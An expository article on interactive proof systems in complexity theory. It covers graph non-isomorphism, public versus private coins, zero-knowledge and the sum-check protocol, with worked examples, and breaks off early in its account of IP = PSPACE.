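# Interactive proofs: how a weak verifier can check an unboundedly powerful prover

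## Provers, verifiers and a first example: two graphs that do not match

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a party with little computing power, the verifier, tests the claims of a party with far more, the prover. The prover may be lying, and the verifier cannot check the claims by doing the computation itself. The study of interactive proofs belongs to computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve.

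The verifier is assumed to be too weak to repeat the prover's computation. It could read a written proof if there were one short enough, but for a great many claims nobody knows of one. The verifier can instead ask the prover questions. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) compares this with a courtroom, where a witness who withstands a hard cross-examination has established something even though nobody has written down a derivation of it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which introduced the term "interactive proof system", uses the example of a lecture room. It distinguishes proofs that can go into a book from those better "explained in class", where the lecturer only has to answer the questions listeners ask instead of anticipating all of them.

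At the end of the conversation, the verifier has strong statistical evidence for the claim, with a small and known chance of error, but not the certainty that a reader of mathematics gets from a derivation.

### Easy to solve, easy to check, possible in a small memory

One way to find out whether any two of n guests share a birthday is to compare every pair. This takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand guests, which a computer can do quickly. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, and complexity theorists use this as their working definition of feasible computation. The definition is generous, since it allows n^100 steps, but it excludes methods whose work doubles with every extra item, such as trying every way to divide n guests between two rooms. There are 2^n ways to do this, or about 10^30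 for a hundred guests.

Now the host wants to seat all n guests at ten tables so that no two who are feuding share one. Finding such a plan may be very hard, but the host can easily check a proposed plan against the list of feuds. NP is the class of problems like this one, whose "yes" answers have short certificates (here, a seating plan) that a polynomial-time computation can check. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. If no acceptable plan exists, it is unclear what anyone could give the host to show it, other than a list of all 10^n plans with a feuding pair marked in each. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP have no short certificates for their "no" answers, but nobody has proved it.

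PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses on a very large board. There are far too many possible games to list, but a computer can play through them one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it never stores much more than a single game. PSPACE contains NP because a computer can also try every possible certificate in turn, reusing its memory in the same way. Theorists believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, but this too is unproven.

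### What each side has to guarantee

In an interactive proof both parties see the same input, for instance a feud list together with the claim that no seating plan exists. The verifier works in polynomial time and may toss coins. The prover has no limits whatever. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Two conditions make this a proof system:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, there is a prover who makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
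- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

The probabilities are over the verifier's coin tosses. IP, short for "interactive polynomial time", is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish in this way. A prover that follows the protocol is called honest, and the completeness guarantee applies to this prover.

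The definition is deliberately asymmetric. Completeness requires only one good prover to exist, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has thought of. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, journal version) points out that the verifier therefore needs no information about the prover and has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. The definition is also asymmetric in that it covers only "yes" answers, so when a claim is false, nobody has to be able to prove that it is false.

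The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional. The 1985 definition required an error that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the input length, while Goldreich asks that the verifier always accept true claims and reject false ones at least half the time. All three definitions give the same class, IP. Repeating the protocol, as in the example below, makes the errors as small as one likes but does not remove them. Proving that the class stays the same when no error is allowed on true claims, as Goldreich asks, therefore requires a separate and harder theorem.

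Babai published a very similar idea in the same year, at the same conference. Beame (2016) describes how the motives differed in *Interactive Proofs*. Babai wanted a natural extension of NP in which the checking could be probabilistic. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff came from cryptography and wanted to measure how much a proof reveals besides the truth of its conclusion. To do that, they first needed a broader notion of proof. Babai called his verifier King Arthur and his prover Merlin, whom he later described as an "infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician" (Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*).

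The two versions differ in who sees the coins. Arthur's messages consist only of his coin tosses, which are called public coins because Merlin sees each toss after it is made, though he cannot predict the next. In the version of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier tosses its coins in private and sends only what it computes from them. They wrote in 1985 that they believed private coins to be strictly more powerful, and the best-known example of an interactive proof makes that belief easy to understand.

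### A hexagon and two triangles

A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic, or match, if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Here are two graphs on six numbered points:

- Graph A has the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. It is a hexagon.
- Graph B has the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. It is a pair of separate triangles.

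One graph is a ring of six points, and the other is two separate rings of three. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has exactly two neighbours, so counting points, lines and neighbours does not distinguish them. They still do not match, because renumbering the points cannot split a ring of six into two rings of three.

A prover can show that two graphs match by writing down the renumbering, so the matching problem is in NP. Showing that they do not match this way would require ruling out every renumbering, since one that fails is no evidence. There are n! renumberings of n points, which is 720 for six points and more than 10^32 for thirty. A hexagon and two triangles are easy to tell apart without a prover, but Rao (2024) notes in *IP = PSPACE* that it is unknown whether non-matching has short certificates for graphs in general.

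Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way to prove it by conversation. One round goes like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B. Say it chooses A.
2. The verifier shuffles the numbers at random. Say 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 6, 4 becomes 2, 5 stays 5 and 6 becomes 3. The lines of A turn into 4–1, 1–6, 6–2, 2–5, 5–3 and 3–4.
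3. The verifier sends the shuffled graph, with its lines in a neutral order, and asks which of the two it came from.
4. The prover answers. Starting from point 1 it can walk to 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and back to 1, a ring of six, so it answers A.
5. The verifier accepts the round if the answer agrees with the coin.

If the coin had chosen B, the same shuffle would have produced two triangles, on the points 1, 4, 6 and 2, 3, 5, and the prover would have answered B. As long as the two graphs do not match, a prover who can recognise a graph under any numbering is always right. This is easy with six points. With large graphs it may take enormous computing power, which the prover has by definition. The verifier's work stays small, because it only tosses a coin, shuffles the numbering and compares the prover's answer with the toss.

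Suppose now that the prover is lying and the two graphs match. Let A be the hexagon as before, and let B be a hexagon with its points in the order 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 6. A hexagon can be numbered in 60 different ways, and each arises from 12 of the 720 shuffles of A and 12 of the 720 shuffles of B. The graph the prover receives is therefore equally likely to have come from either. The prover can't learn the result of the coin flip from it, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2, however much computing power it has.

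A lying prover has a 1/2 chance of passing one round, which is above the permitted 1/3. The verifier can lower that chance by running more rounds, with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle each time, and requiring a correct answer in every one. Two rounds lower it to 1/4, and twenty lower it to 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. An honest prover still always passes, because it never errs. The extra rounds don't require more messages. In the original version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends all its shuffled graphs in a single message, one for each line in the graph, and the prover returns all its answers in another.

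Repetition works for any interactive proof, so the exact thresholds hardly matter. If even an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can't require success every time, so it repeats the protocol and takes the majority result. Suppose it accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on repeated trials, then shows that 250 repetitions are enough to push both kinds of error below one in a million. The error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions, while the verifier's work grows only linearly.

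Goldreich illustrates the idea with a tasting. Athena claims that nectar from the new jars is worse than nectar from the old ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each at random from one sort or the other, and she names the source of every glass. He concludes that she is "either right or extremely lucky". The verifier's conclusion has the same form, and it is easy to overstate. The figure of 1 in 1,048,576 is the chance that a false claim would survive twenty rounds. The chance that a surviving claim is false also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, which soundness does not specify.

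### Showing the prover the coins

Goldwasser and Sipser proved, in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986), that anything provable with private coins is also provable with public ones, with only two extra messages. This showed that the belief stated in 1985 was wrong. The result holds even though this protocol seems to need a private coin, since a lying prover who saw the coin could read off the answer.

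The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* presents a public-coin proof for graphs that replaces the guessing game with a question about the size of a collection, made up of every numbered graph that matches A or B. If A and B match each other, the graphs that match A are the same ones that match B. If they do not, the collection contains two separate families, and it would be twice as large if the two families were the same size. Their sizes can differ, however. There are 60 numbered hexagons but only 10 numbered pairs of triangles, because more renumberings leave a pair of triangles unchanged. The proof corrects for this by counting each graph once for every renumbering that leaves it unchanged. A hexagon has 12 of these and a pair of triangles has 72, so both families count as 720 (60 × 12 and 10 × 72). For any two graphs on n points, the corrected size is n! if they match and 2·n! if they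 do not, which is 720 or 1,440 for graphs on six points.

The prover now has to convince the verifier that a collection too large to list has the larger of two possible sizes. The verifier randomly picks a hash function, which is a rule that scatters all possible members over a fixed number of addresses (4,096 would suit this case), and one of those addresses, then announces both. The prover must produce a member of the collection that sits at that address, along with the renumbering that shows it belongs. It can do so at least 26 per cent of the time if the collection has 1,440 members, and at most 18 per cent of the time if it has 720. By repeating the test enough times, the verifier can tell the two rates apart. The verifier's choices don't need to be secret, because a lying prover who knows the hash function and the address still cannot produce a member that does not exist.

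The proof of the general theorem uses the same idea. The prover uses hashing to show that a large share of the private verifier's possible coin tosses would have led it to accept.

Hidden coins therefore add almost nothing to what a prover can establish. They do make protocols easier to invent, as the graph example suggests, while public coins are easier to reason about, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought both definitions worth keeping for that reason. The theorem does not account for the honest prover's running time. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, point out that the conversion increases it by more than any polynomial factor, which matters when the prover is a real computer rather than one assumed to have unlimited power.

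A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it, which makes it as hard as any of them. The seating problem is NP-complete, but matching graphs is one of the few problems in NP for which researchers have found neither a fast algorithm nor a proof of NP-completeness. Goldreich and colleagues combined their protocol with the work on public coins to show that if matching graphs were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes above NP, would collapse to its second level. Few theorists expect such a collapse, so the result is evidence that matching graphs is not among the hardest problems in NP.

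### Why conversation needs coins, and coins need a prover

Without coin tosses, a conversation with the prover gives the verifier no advantage over a written proof. The verifier may ask as many questions as its time allows, and each may depend on earlier answers, but it always reacts to the same answers in the same way. The prover, with its unlimited power, can therefore work out every question in advance and write down the whole exchange. The verifier reads this document, checks that each question is the one it would have asked, and checks that it would have accepted at the end. If a false claim had a document that passed these checks, a prover could convince the verifier in conversation by giving the same answers, which the protocol rules out. The document is therefore a short certificate, and the problem is in NP.

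The graph protocol fails if the verifier follows a fixed schedule, such as first A with one particular shuffle, then B with another. A lying prover can look up the schedule and answer all twenty rounds correctly, even though the two graphs match.

Goldreich argues that interactive proofs go beyond NP because the verifier may err on false claims, and that coin tosses matter because they make such errors possible. Suppose a verifier tosses coins but has zero probability of accepting a false claim. Then the coin tosses and the prover's answers from one accepting conversation would form a certificate. Every true claim would have one, and no false claim could, since a single accepting conversation would mean a nonzero chance of error. Raising the 2/3 in the completeness condition to 1 leaves the class unchanged, but lowering the 1/3 in the soundness condition to 0 reduces it to NP. Going beyond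 NP therefore requires some chance of accepting a false claim, though repetition can make that chance as small as one likes.

Without a prover, a verifier that tosses coins can solve only the problems in BPP, which are those that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with a small chance of error. Mennicke (2026) notes in *Interactive Proof Systems* that these problems belong to IP trivially, because the verifier can solve them without talking to anyone. Complexity theorists don't expect BPP to be large. Under conjectures that many of them find reasonable, every problem in it also has a polynomial-time algorithm that tosses no coins.

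Each ingredient alone therefore adds little or nothing. Around 1990, researchers proved that the two together reach all of PSPACE, which came as a surprise.

### Convinced, and none the wiser

Mennicke opens his lecture by asking whether a rational mathematician could come to believe a formal claim without any idea how to prove it. The verifier is in that position after twenty rounds of the graph protocol. It has very good reason to think that the graphs differ, but it has not learned where they differ. It also cannot convince anyone else by showing them a record of the conversation, because the record is just a list of shuffled graphs, each labelled with the graph it came from. The verifier could have written that list by itself, since it knew every answer before it asked.

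An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if, whenever the claim is true, the verifier can feasibly compute only what it could have feasibly computed if, instead of having the conversation, it had simply been told that the claim is true. This must hold even for a verifier that breaks the protocol to extract more information.

The second sentence is a problem for the simple graph protocol. Mennicke calls the protocol zero-knowledge, which is true if the verifier follows the rules, but Goldreich and colleagues describe it as "probably nonzero-knowledge". A dishonest verifier could send a third graph that it had not made by shuffling A or B, and learn from the prover's reply which of the two it matches, if either. The verifier might not have been able to work that out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same leak in an earlier protocol of their own, where the verifier sends numbers and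 the prover reports which of them are squares in a certain modular arithmetic. A verifier that sends 42 instead of a number it has constructed learns whether 42 is a square in that arithmetic.

Goldreich and colleagues repaired the graph protocol so that it withstands such verifiers. They also showed that, if secure encryption exists, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. The host's planner could therefore convince the host that an acceptable seating plan exists without revealing anything about who sits where.

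## Counting the solutions of a formula: the sum-check protocol

The host's planner can prove that an acceptable seating plan exists by handing one over. Proving that exactly 4,000 plans are acceptable, or that none is, looks much harder. The sum-check protocol, which researchers found at the end of 1989, is an interactive proof for such claims. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a sum that has too many terms for the verifier to add up itself.

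Theorists usually state the problem in terms of logical formulas, since every problem in NP translates into one. For example, the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) has three variables, each of which can be true (1) or false (0), so there are eight possible assignments. Four of them satisfy the formula: 100, 101, 011 and 111, where the digits give the values of x1, x2 and x3 in order.

Suppose a prover claims that exactly 4 assignments satisfy this formula. It can list the four, and anyone can check them, but the list only shows that there are at least four. To rule out a fifth, the prover would have to go through the remaining assignments. Only four remain here, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments. Some formulas allow shortcuts, but nobody has found one that works for all formulas. The list of solutions may also be too long to write down, since a formula with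 100 variables can easily have 10^20 of them.

Claiming that a formula has no solution means claiming that the count is 0, so the prover has no solutions to list. The class co-NP consists of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and deciding that a formula has no solution is as hard as any problem in this class. An interactive proof for exact counts would therefore cover all of co-NP.

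### Why theorists expected conversation to fail here

Researchers had found interactive proofs for a few problems not known to be in NP, such as showing that two graphs are not isomorphic. Still, according to Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, theorists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP and did not contain the hardest problems in co-NP.

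Researchers had reasons to doubt that interactive proofs could show that a formula has no solution. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that if a conversation with a fixed number of messages could do this, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Their result didn't cover conversations in which the number of messages grows with the input, but Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, gave evidence against those too. They constructed a black box that all parties can query but not look inside, and proved that when this box is available, some problem in co-NP has no interactive proof.

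In such a construction, the box takes a string of n zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1, and the prover claims that it returns 0 on all 2^n strings. Suppose the claim is true and the prover can convince the verifier. Because the verifier has time to try only a tiny fraction of the strings, there is some string it almost never tries during that conversation. Now change the box to return 1 on that string. The claim is now false, but a prover who gives the same answers as before will still almost always convince the verifier.

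The black-box result did not prove that interaction fails for real formulas, which are not black boxes. But most proof techniques of the time still worked when a black box was added, so they could not prove a claim that becomes false when one is added. *Lecture Notes 22*, a course handout on IP = PSPACE, cautiously concludes that either interactive proofs are not much stronger than written ones, or showing that they are requires a new kind of technique. People leaned towards the first, more pessimistic possibility. Babai describes the black-box result as part of an "emotional barrier", and admits that he too found it plausible that IP did not contain co-NP. Using several provers who cannot talk to each other, then a recent variant, did not seem to help either, because such proofs fail with the same black box.

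### November and December 1989

On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends to say that he had an interactive proof, with several provers, for the permanent of a matrix. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of n! products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. If rows stand for boys, columns for girls, and an entry is 1 when the pair is willing to dance and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to pair everybody off. The determinant, which is defined the same way except that some of the products get a minus sign, is easy to compute, but nobody knows a fast method for the permanent.

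This was an ambitious target because Seinosuke Toda had recently proved that counting problems like this one are at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy, including co-NP. A blog history, *the speed of communication* (2012), lists Toda's theorem as one of the motivations for the work that followed.

Nisan started from research on testing computer programs. Richard Lipton had noticed that a program that computes the permanent correctly for most matrices can be used to find the permanent of a given n × n matrix A, even though it may fail on A itself. One picks a random matrix B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (n+1)B. The permanent of A + zB is a polynomial in z of degree at most n, so these n + 1 values determine it, and its value at z = 0 is the permanent of A. This ties the permanent of any one matrix to the permanents of many others, which makes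 it hard to lie about one of them consistently.

Nisan's proof worked even though the black-box result had suggested that no such proof existed. The same black box had also ruled out single provers, so people who knew this began to wonder whether one prover might be enough, Babai recalls. Lance Fortnow, who had helped build the black box, pursued the question. The answer came in Chicago on 11 December, and two days later Fortnow emailed about three dozen people a single-prover protocol by Carsten Lund, himself, Howard Karloff and Nisan. Lund and colleagues believe that theirs was the first theorem to go against a published black-box result. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that he had extended the method to all of PSPACE.

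In the December protocol, the prover states the permanent of an n × n matrix. The verifier asks for the permanents of n smaller matrices that determine the original permanent, checks that the answers fit the original claim, and uses random numbers to merge the n claims into a single claim about one smaller matrix. It repeats this until the matrix has a single entry, which is its own permanent. If the original claim was false, at least one of the claims about the smaller matrices must also be false, and merging almost never turns a false claim into a true one. A prover that starts with a false claim is therefore very likely to end with a false claim about a single number that the verifier can see.

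Counting the solutions of a formula this way requires translating the formula into a matrix, which is clumsy. In a fable Babai tells about the discovery, a seating problem for 150 knights becomes a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, found that the same idea works directly on the formula. The rest of this section explains their simpler version.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

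Arithmetisation means rewriting a logical formula as a polynomial that gives the same answers when its variables are 0 or 1. There are three rules:

- "x and y" becomes xy, which is 1 only if both are 1.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The last term is there because x + y alone would give 2 when both are true.

Under these rules (x1 or x2) becomes x1 + x2 − x1x2, and (not x2 or x3) becomes 1 − x2 + x2x3. The whole formula becomes their product:

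g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x2 + x2x3)

The polynomial g is 1 on each of the four satisfying assignments and 0 on the other four, so the number of solutions is the sum of g over all eight assignments. The verifier can quickly write g in this factored form and easily evaluate it bracket by bracket. It should not multiply the brackets out, because for a long formula that could produce exponentially many terms.

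Unlike the formula, g also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. Setting x1 to 5 has no meaning in logic, but the verifier can easily compute g(5, 3, 2), and the protocol depends on such evaluations. The verifier could not do them with a black box that accepts only zeros and ones, so the evidence of 1988 does not apply to the protocol.

### Why two polynomials rarely agree

The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101. It uses only the numbers 0 to 100, and adding or subtracting 101 repeatedly brings any other result back into that range. So 60 + 50 becomes 9, and −28 becomes 73. Division also works because 101 is prime, which means every number except 0 can be multiplied by some number in the range to give 1. For example, 2 × 51 = 102, which becomes 1. A finite field is a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of this kind.

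In a field, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots (points where its value is 0). If r is a root, dividing the polynomial by X − r leaves a polynomial of degree d − 1. Any other root must be a root of this quotient, because a product in a field is 0 only if one of its factors is. The division can be repeated at most d times, since by then only a nonzero constant is left. The argument relies on being able to divide by any nonzero element, which is not possible modulo 6 because 6 is not prime. There, 3X has degree 1 but three roots: 0, 2 and 4.

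Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d and they agree exactly where it is 0. If a point is picked at random from a field with p elements, the two polynomials agree there with probability at most d/p.

The same fact holds for whole numbers, but there is no way to pick a whole number at random so that all are equally likely, and the numbers in a long calculation could become too long to write down. A finite field avoids both problems. To pick a number modulo 101, the verifier can toss seven coins, which give a number from 0 to 127, and try again if the result is 101 or more. If too many tries in a row fail, Lund and colleagues let the verifier accept, which adds only slightly to the chance of error and never causes an honest prover to be rejected.

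### An honest prover counts four solutions

The prover claims that the sum of g over all eight assignments is 4. Each round removes one variable from the sum.

1. The prover leaves x1 open, calling it X, and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. The result is 2X + 1, which it sends. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and works out 2·5 + 1 = 11. The new claim is that g(5, x2, x3), summed over the four settings of x2 and x3, is 11.
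2. The prover leaves x2 open and adds up over x3, with x1 fixed at 5. It sends 4X² − 13X + 10. At 0 and 1 this gives 10 + 1 = 11, which matches. The verifier picks 3, and the polynomial gives 36 − 39 + 10 = 7. The new claim is that g(5, 3, 0) + g(5, 3, 1) is 7.
3. Only x3 remains. The prover sends 14 − 21X, and 14 − 7 = 7 matches. The verifier picks 2, where the polynomial gives 14 − 42 = −28. The claim is now just that g(5, 3, 2) = −28.

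The verifier can check this last claim by itself. The first bracket of g is 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 and the second is 1 − 3 + 6 = 4, so g(5, 3, 2) is −28, and the verifier accepts. It never evaluated g on any of the eight assignments in the original claim.

An honest prover passes every check, so completeness holds with certainty. The verifier sends only its random numbers, so this is a public-coin protocol. The prover must send each polynomial before it sees the number used to test it.

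### A lying prover claims five

Suppose the prover says that the formula has 5 solutions. If it sends the true polynomial 2X + 1, the verifier gets 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 5 and rejects. To pass this check, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 3X + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. The true and false polynomials differ by X, so they agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, which it does with probability 1/101, the new claim is true. The prover can then behave honestly for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier will accept a wrong count.

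With any other number the prover has to defend a new false claim. If the verifier picks 5, 3, and 2 as before, the lie could continue like this:

| Round | Claim | Prover sends | True polynomial | They agree at | Number picked | Next claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3X + 1 | 2X + 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 5X² − 19X + 15 | 4X² − 13X + 10 | 1 and 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
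| 3 | 3 | 14 − 25X | 14 − 21X | 0 | 2 | −36 | −28 |

Every polynomial in the third column passes the check at 0 and 1. The verifier still rejects, because it computes g(5, 3, 2) itself and gets −28, not −36.

A prover can thus pass the intermediate checks with a false polynomial. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of course notes, gives an even smaller example, the polynomial x1 + x2 modulo 7, whose sum over zeros and ones is 4. The prover is honest in the first round but, after the verifier picks 5, sends 4X instead of 5 + X. The values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the verifier expects, so the check passes. But at the random point 3 the false polynomial gives 5 and the true one gives 1, so the final check fails. The intermediate checks only tie each claim to the one before it, so that if the first claim is false, the last one will be too.

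The verifier must also limit the degree of the prover's polynomial in each round. Otherwise, a lying prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that matches the true one everywhere except at 0, and the lie would go undetected in the first round with probability 100/101. The verifier can read the limits off the formula. In this example, g has degree 1 in x1 and x3, and degree 2 in x2 because x2 appears in both brackets.

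### How likely the lie is to succeed

The verifier accepts a false count only if a false claim turns into a true one in some round. Take any round that begins with a false claim. If the prover sends the true polynomial, the check at 0 and 1 fails. If it sends a different one, the next claim is true only if the verifier's random number is a point where the two polynomials agree, and the number of such points is at most the degree. The chance of this is therefore at most 1/101 in the first round, 2/101 in the second and 1/101 in the third. The chance that it happens in at least one round is at most the sum, 4/101, or just under 4 per cent.

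For any polynomial, the bound is the sum of its degrees in the separate variables divided by the size of the field, as Katz states in *ZK Proofs*. MIT uses a slightly looser bound, with the number of variables times the highest degree in any one of them in place of the sum, which would give 6/101 here. Katz's bound is very nearly exact for this example. The prover in the table, which lies as well as possible in each round, succeeds with probability 1 − (100 × 99 × 100)/101³, or about 3.9 per cent. No amount of computing power can raise this probability, because it is limited by how often two different polynomials can agree.

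The verifier could reduce the error by repeating the protocol, but using a larger prime is easier. The degrees depend only on the formula, so the numerator stays at 4 while the denominator grows. With a 128-bit prime, the error for this formula is below 1 in 10^37, and the arithmetic is still easy for any computer.

A second reason to use a large prime is that arithmetic modulo p can only establish the count modulo p. Modulo 101, a formula with 105 solutions looks the same as one with 4. That can't happen with three variables, since there are only eight assignments, but for n variables the prime has to be larger than 2^n in general. *Lecture Notes 22* takes one between 2^n and 2^(n+1). In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover picks the prime and supplies a short proof that it is prime, so the verifier doesn't have to find one.

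The danger is greatest for claims that a formula has no solution. The example formula has four solutions, and 4 = 0 modulo 2, so a prover working modulo 2 could truthfully report a sum of 0. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), which uses sum-check to prove results about the limits of circuits, faces this problem because its construction fixes p in advance. It therefore gives each satisfying assignment a different label, the product of the variables that are true in it. For the example formula the labels add up to x1 + x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x2x3. Because the labels are all different, they cannot cancel, so their sum is the zero polynomial only if the formula has no solutions. To test whether the sum is the zero polynomial, the verifier picks a random point and uses sum-check to confirm the polynomial's value there.

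### What each side has to compute

In a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each joining three variables with "or", every clause adds at most 1 to the degree in each of its three variables, so the degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a prime just above 2^100, the chance of error is below 1 in 10^27. The prover sends 100 polynomials with at most 1,300 coefficients in total, or about 16 kilobytes. The verifier sends at most 100 random numbers, checks each polynomial at 0 and 1, and evaluates the formula's polynomial once at the end. A phone could do the verifier's work in well under a second.

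The prover has far more work to do. To find its first polynomial, it needs the sum over all settings of the other 99 variables for at least two values of X. Computing these sums term by term means adding 2^100 terms, or about 10^30. A machine that handled a billion billion terms per second would need 40,000 years for this first message. In each later round, each sum has half as many terms as in the round before, so the total is at most a small multiple of 2^n. In the three-variable example, the honest prover evaluates g 16 times (8, 6 and 2 times in the three rounds), and the verifier evaluates it once.

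The prover has to do too much work for this form of the protocol to be usable on large formulas. Practical systems apply sum-check to sums with far fewer terms, which come from computations that the prover can carry out.

The conversation also takes n rounds, one for each variable. Lund and colleagues note that theirs was the first interactive proof that seemed to need more rounds for larger inputs. The theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos implies that reducing the rounds to a fixed number would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so most theorists expect this to be impossible.

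The verifier can do without the conversation if it does much more work. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016) gives a proof of the exact count that the prover writes down once and the verifier checks with a few random choices, in time roughly 2^(n/2). The proof splits the n variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) settings of the first half has a subtotal, which is the number of settings of the second half that satisfy the formula with it, and the prover's message lets the verifier check all the subtotals together. For 100 variables this takes about 10^15 steps, which a large computer can manage. For 200 variables it takes about 10^30, whereas the sum-check protocol only goes from 100 rounds to 200.

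## Proving a winning strategy in a game: the theorem IP = PSPACE

*The Fable of the Chessmaster* (2006), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, retells Steven Rudich's story of a man who claims to be God. When a crowd asks for proof, he beats Garry Kasparov at chess. The crowd is unimpressed, so he adds that nobody can ever beat him when he plays White, and invites them to try every possible sequence of moves. Someone objects that there are more sequences than atoms in the universe, so even if the man won every day for a century, some untried sequence might still defeat him. Aaronson replies that the crowd could still test the claim by asking a short series of random questions, each following up on the last answer, which would either convince them or expose the man.

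The questions are about polynomials, as in the sum-check protocol. But that protocol is for proving how many assignments satisfy a formula, and the man's claim has a different form.

### A game written as a formula

White can force a win within a given number of moves if there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White such that, for every reply to that, and so on, White has won by the end. Fourteen bits are enough to describe a move: six for the square a piece leaves, six for the square it reaches, and two for the piece a pawn turns into on the last rank. The claim then looks like this:

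there is x1, …, there is x14, for all x15, …, for all x28, there is x29, … : White has won

The part after the colon is an ordinary logical condition on the bits, which a computer can check by replaying the game from the opening position and counting an illegal move as a loss for whoever made it. The weaker claim that White can avoid losing has the same form, with "Black has not won" at the end.

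A formula of this kind, in which "there is" or "for all" governs every variable, is called a quantified Boolean formula. It is either true or false, so it has no solutions to count. Lyuu (2007) describes such a formula as a game between two players, "there is" and "for all", who take turns setting the variables. The "there is" player wants the condition at the end to be true, and the formula is true if that player has a winning strategy.

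The formula "for all x there is y such that exactly one of x, y is true" describes a two-move game. One player sets x, then the other sees it and sets y to the opposite value, so the formula is true. If we swap the quantifiers, the player who wants exactly one true variable has to move first. The opponent then copies that value, so the formula is false.

### Why no problem in PSPACE is harder

Like noughts and crosses, the problem of deciding whether a quantified formula is true is in PSPACE, because a computer can try the possibilities one at a time and reuse its memory. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in 1973 that it is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE translates into it.

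The translation turns a long computation into a short game. Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory. It has at most 2^100 states, so after 2^100 steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. One player claims that the computer gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" within 2^100 steps. To support this, the player names the state at the halfway point. The opponent picks one of the two halves to dispute, the first player names the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are disputing a single step of the computation, which anyone can check.

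In the formula, each round becomes "there is a midpoint such that, for either half, …". Writing down the midpoint takes about 100 variables and picking the half takes one more, so a computation of 10^30 steps becomes a formula with about ten thousand variables. The "for all" is essential because spelling out both halves separately would double the formula's length at every round.

The verifier could try to play this game against the prover, picking halves at random. If the computer does not reach "yes", every false claim has at least one false half, but possibly only one. To reach a visibly wrong step, the verifier may have to pick the false half 100 times in a row, which happens with probability 1 in 2^100. Similarly, a chess strategy with a single hole loses only to an opponent who finds it. Polynomials improve the odds because they give the verifier many more than two questions to choose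 from, and only a handful of them let a false claim go undetected.

### Quantifiers as arithmetic

The logical connectives translate into arithmetic as before. For the quantifiers, let a be the value of the rest of the formula when x is 0, and b its value when x is 1. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, uses these rules:

- "for all x" becomes ab, which is 1 only if both values are 1.
- "there is x" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0 only if both values are 0.

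In the small example, "exactly one of x, y is true" becomes g(x, y) = x + y − 2xy. This is x when y is 0, and 1 − x when y is 1. The rule for "there is y" therefore gives 1 − (1 − x)x, or 1 − x + x². This polynomial equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so "for all x" gives 1 × 1 = 1, and the formula is true.

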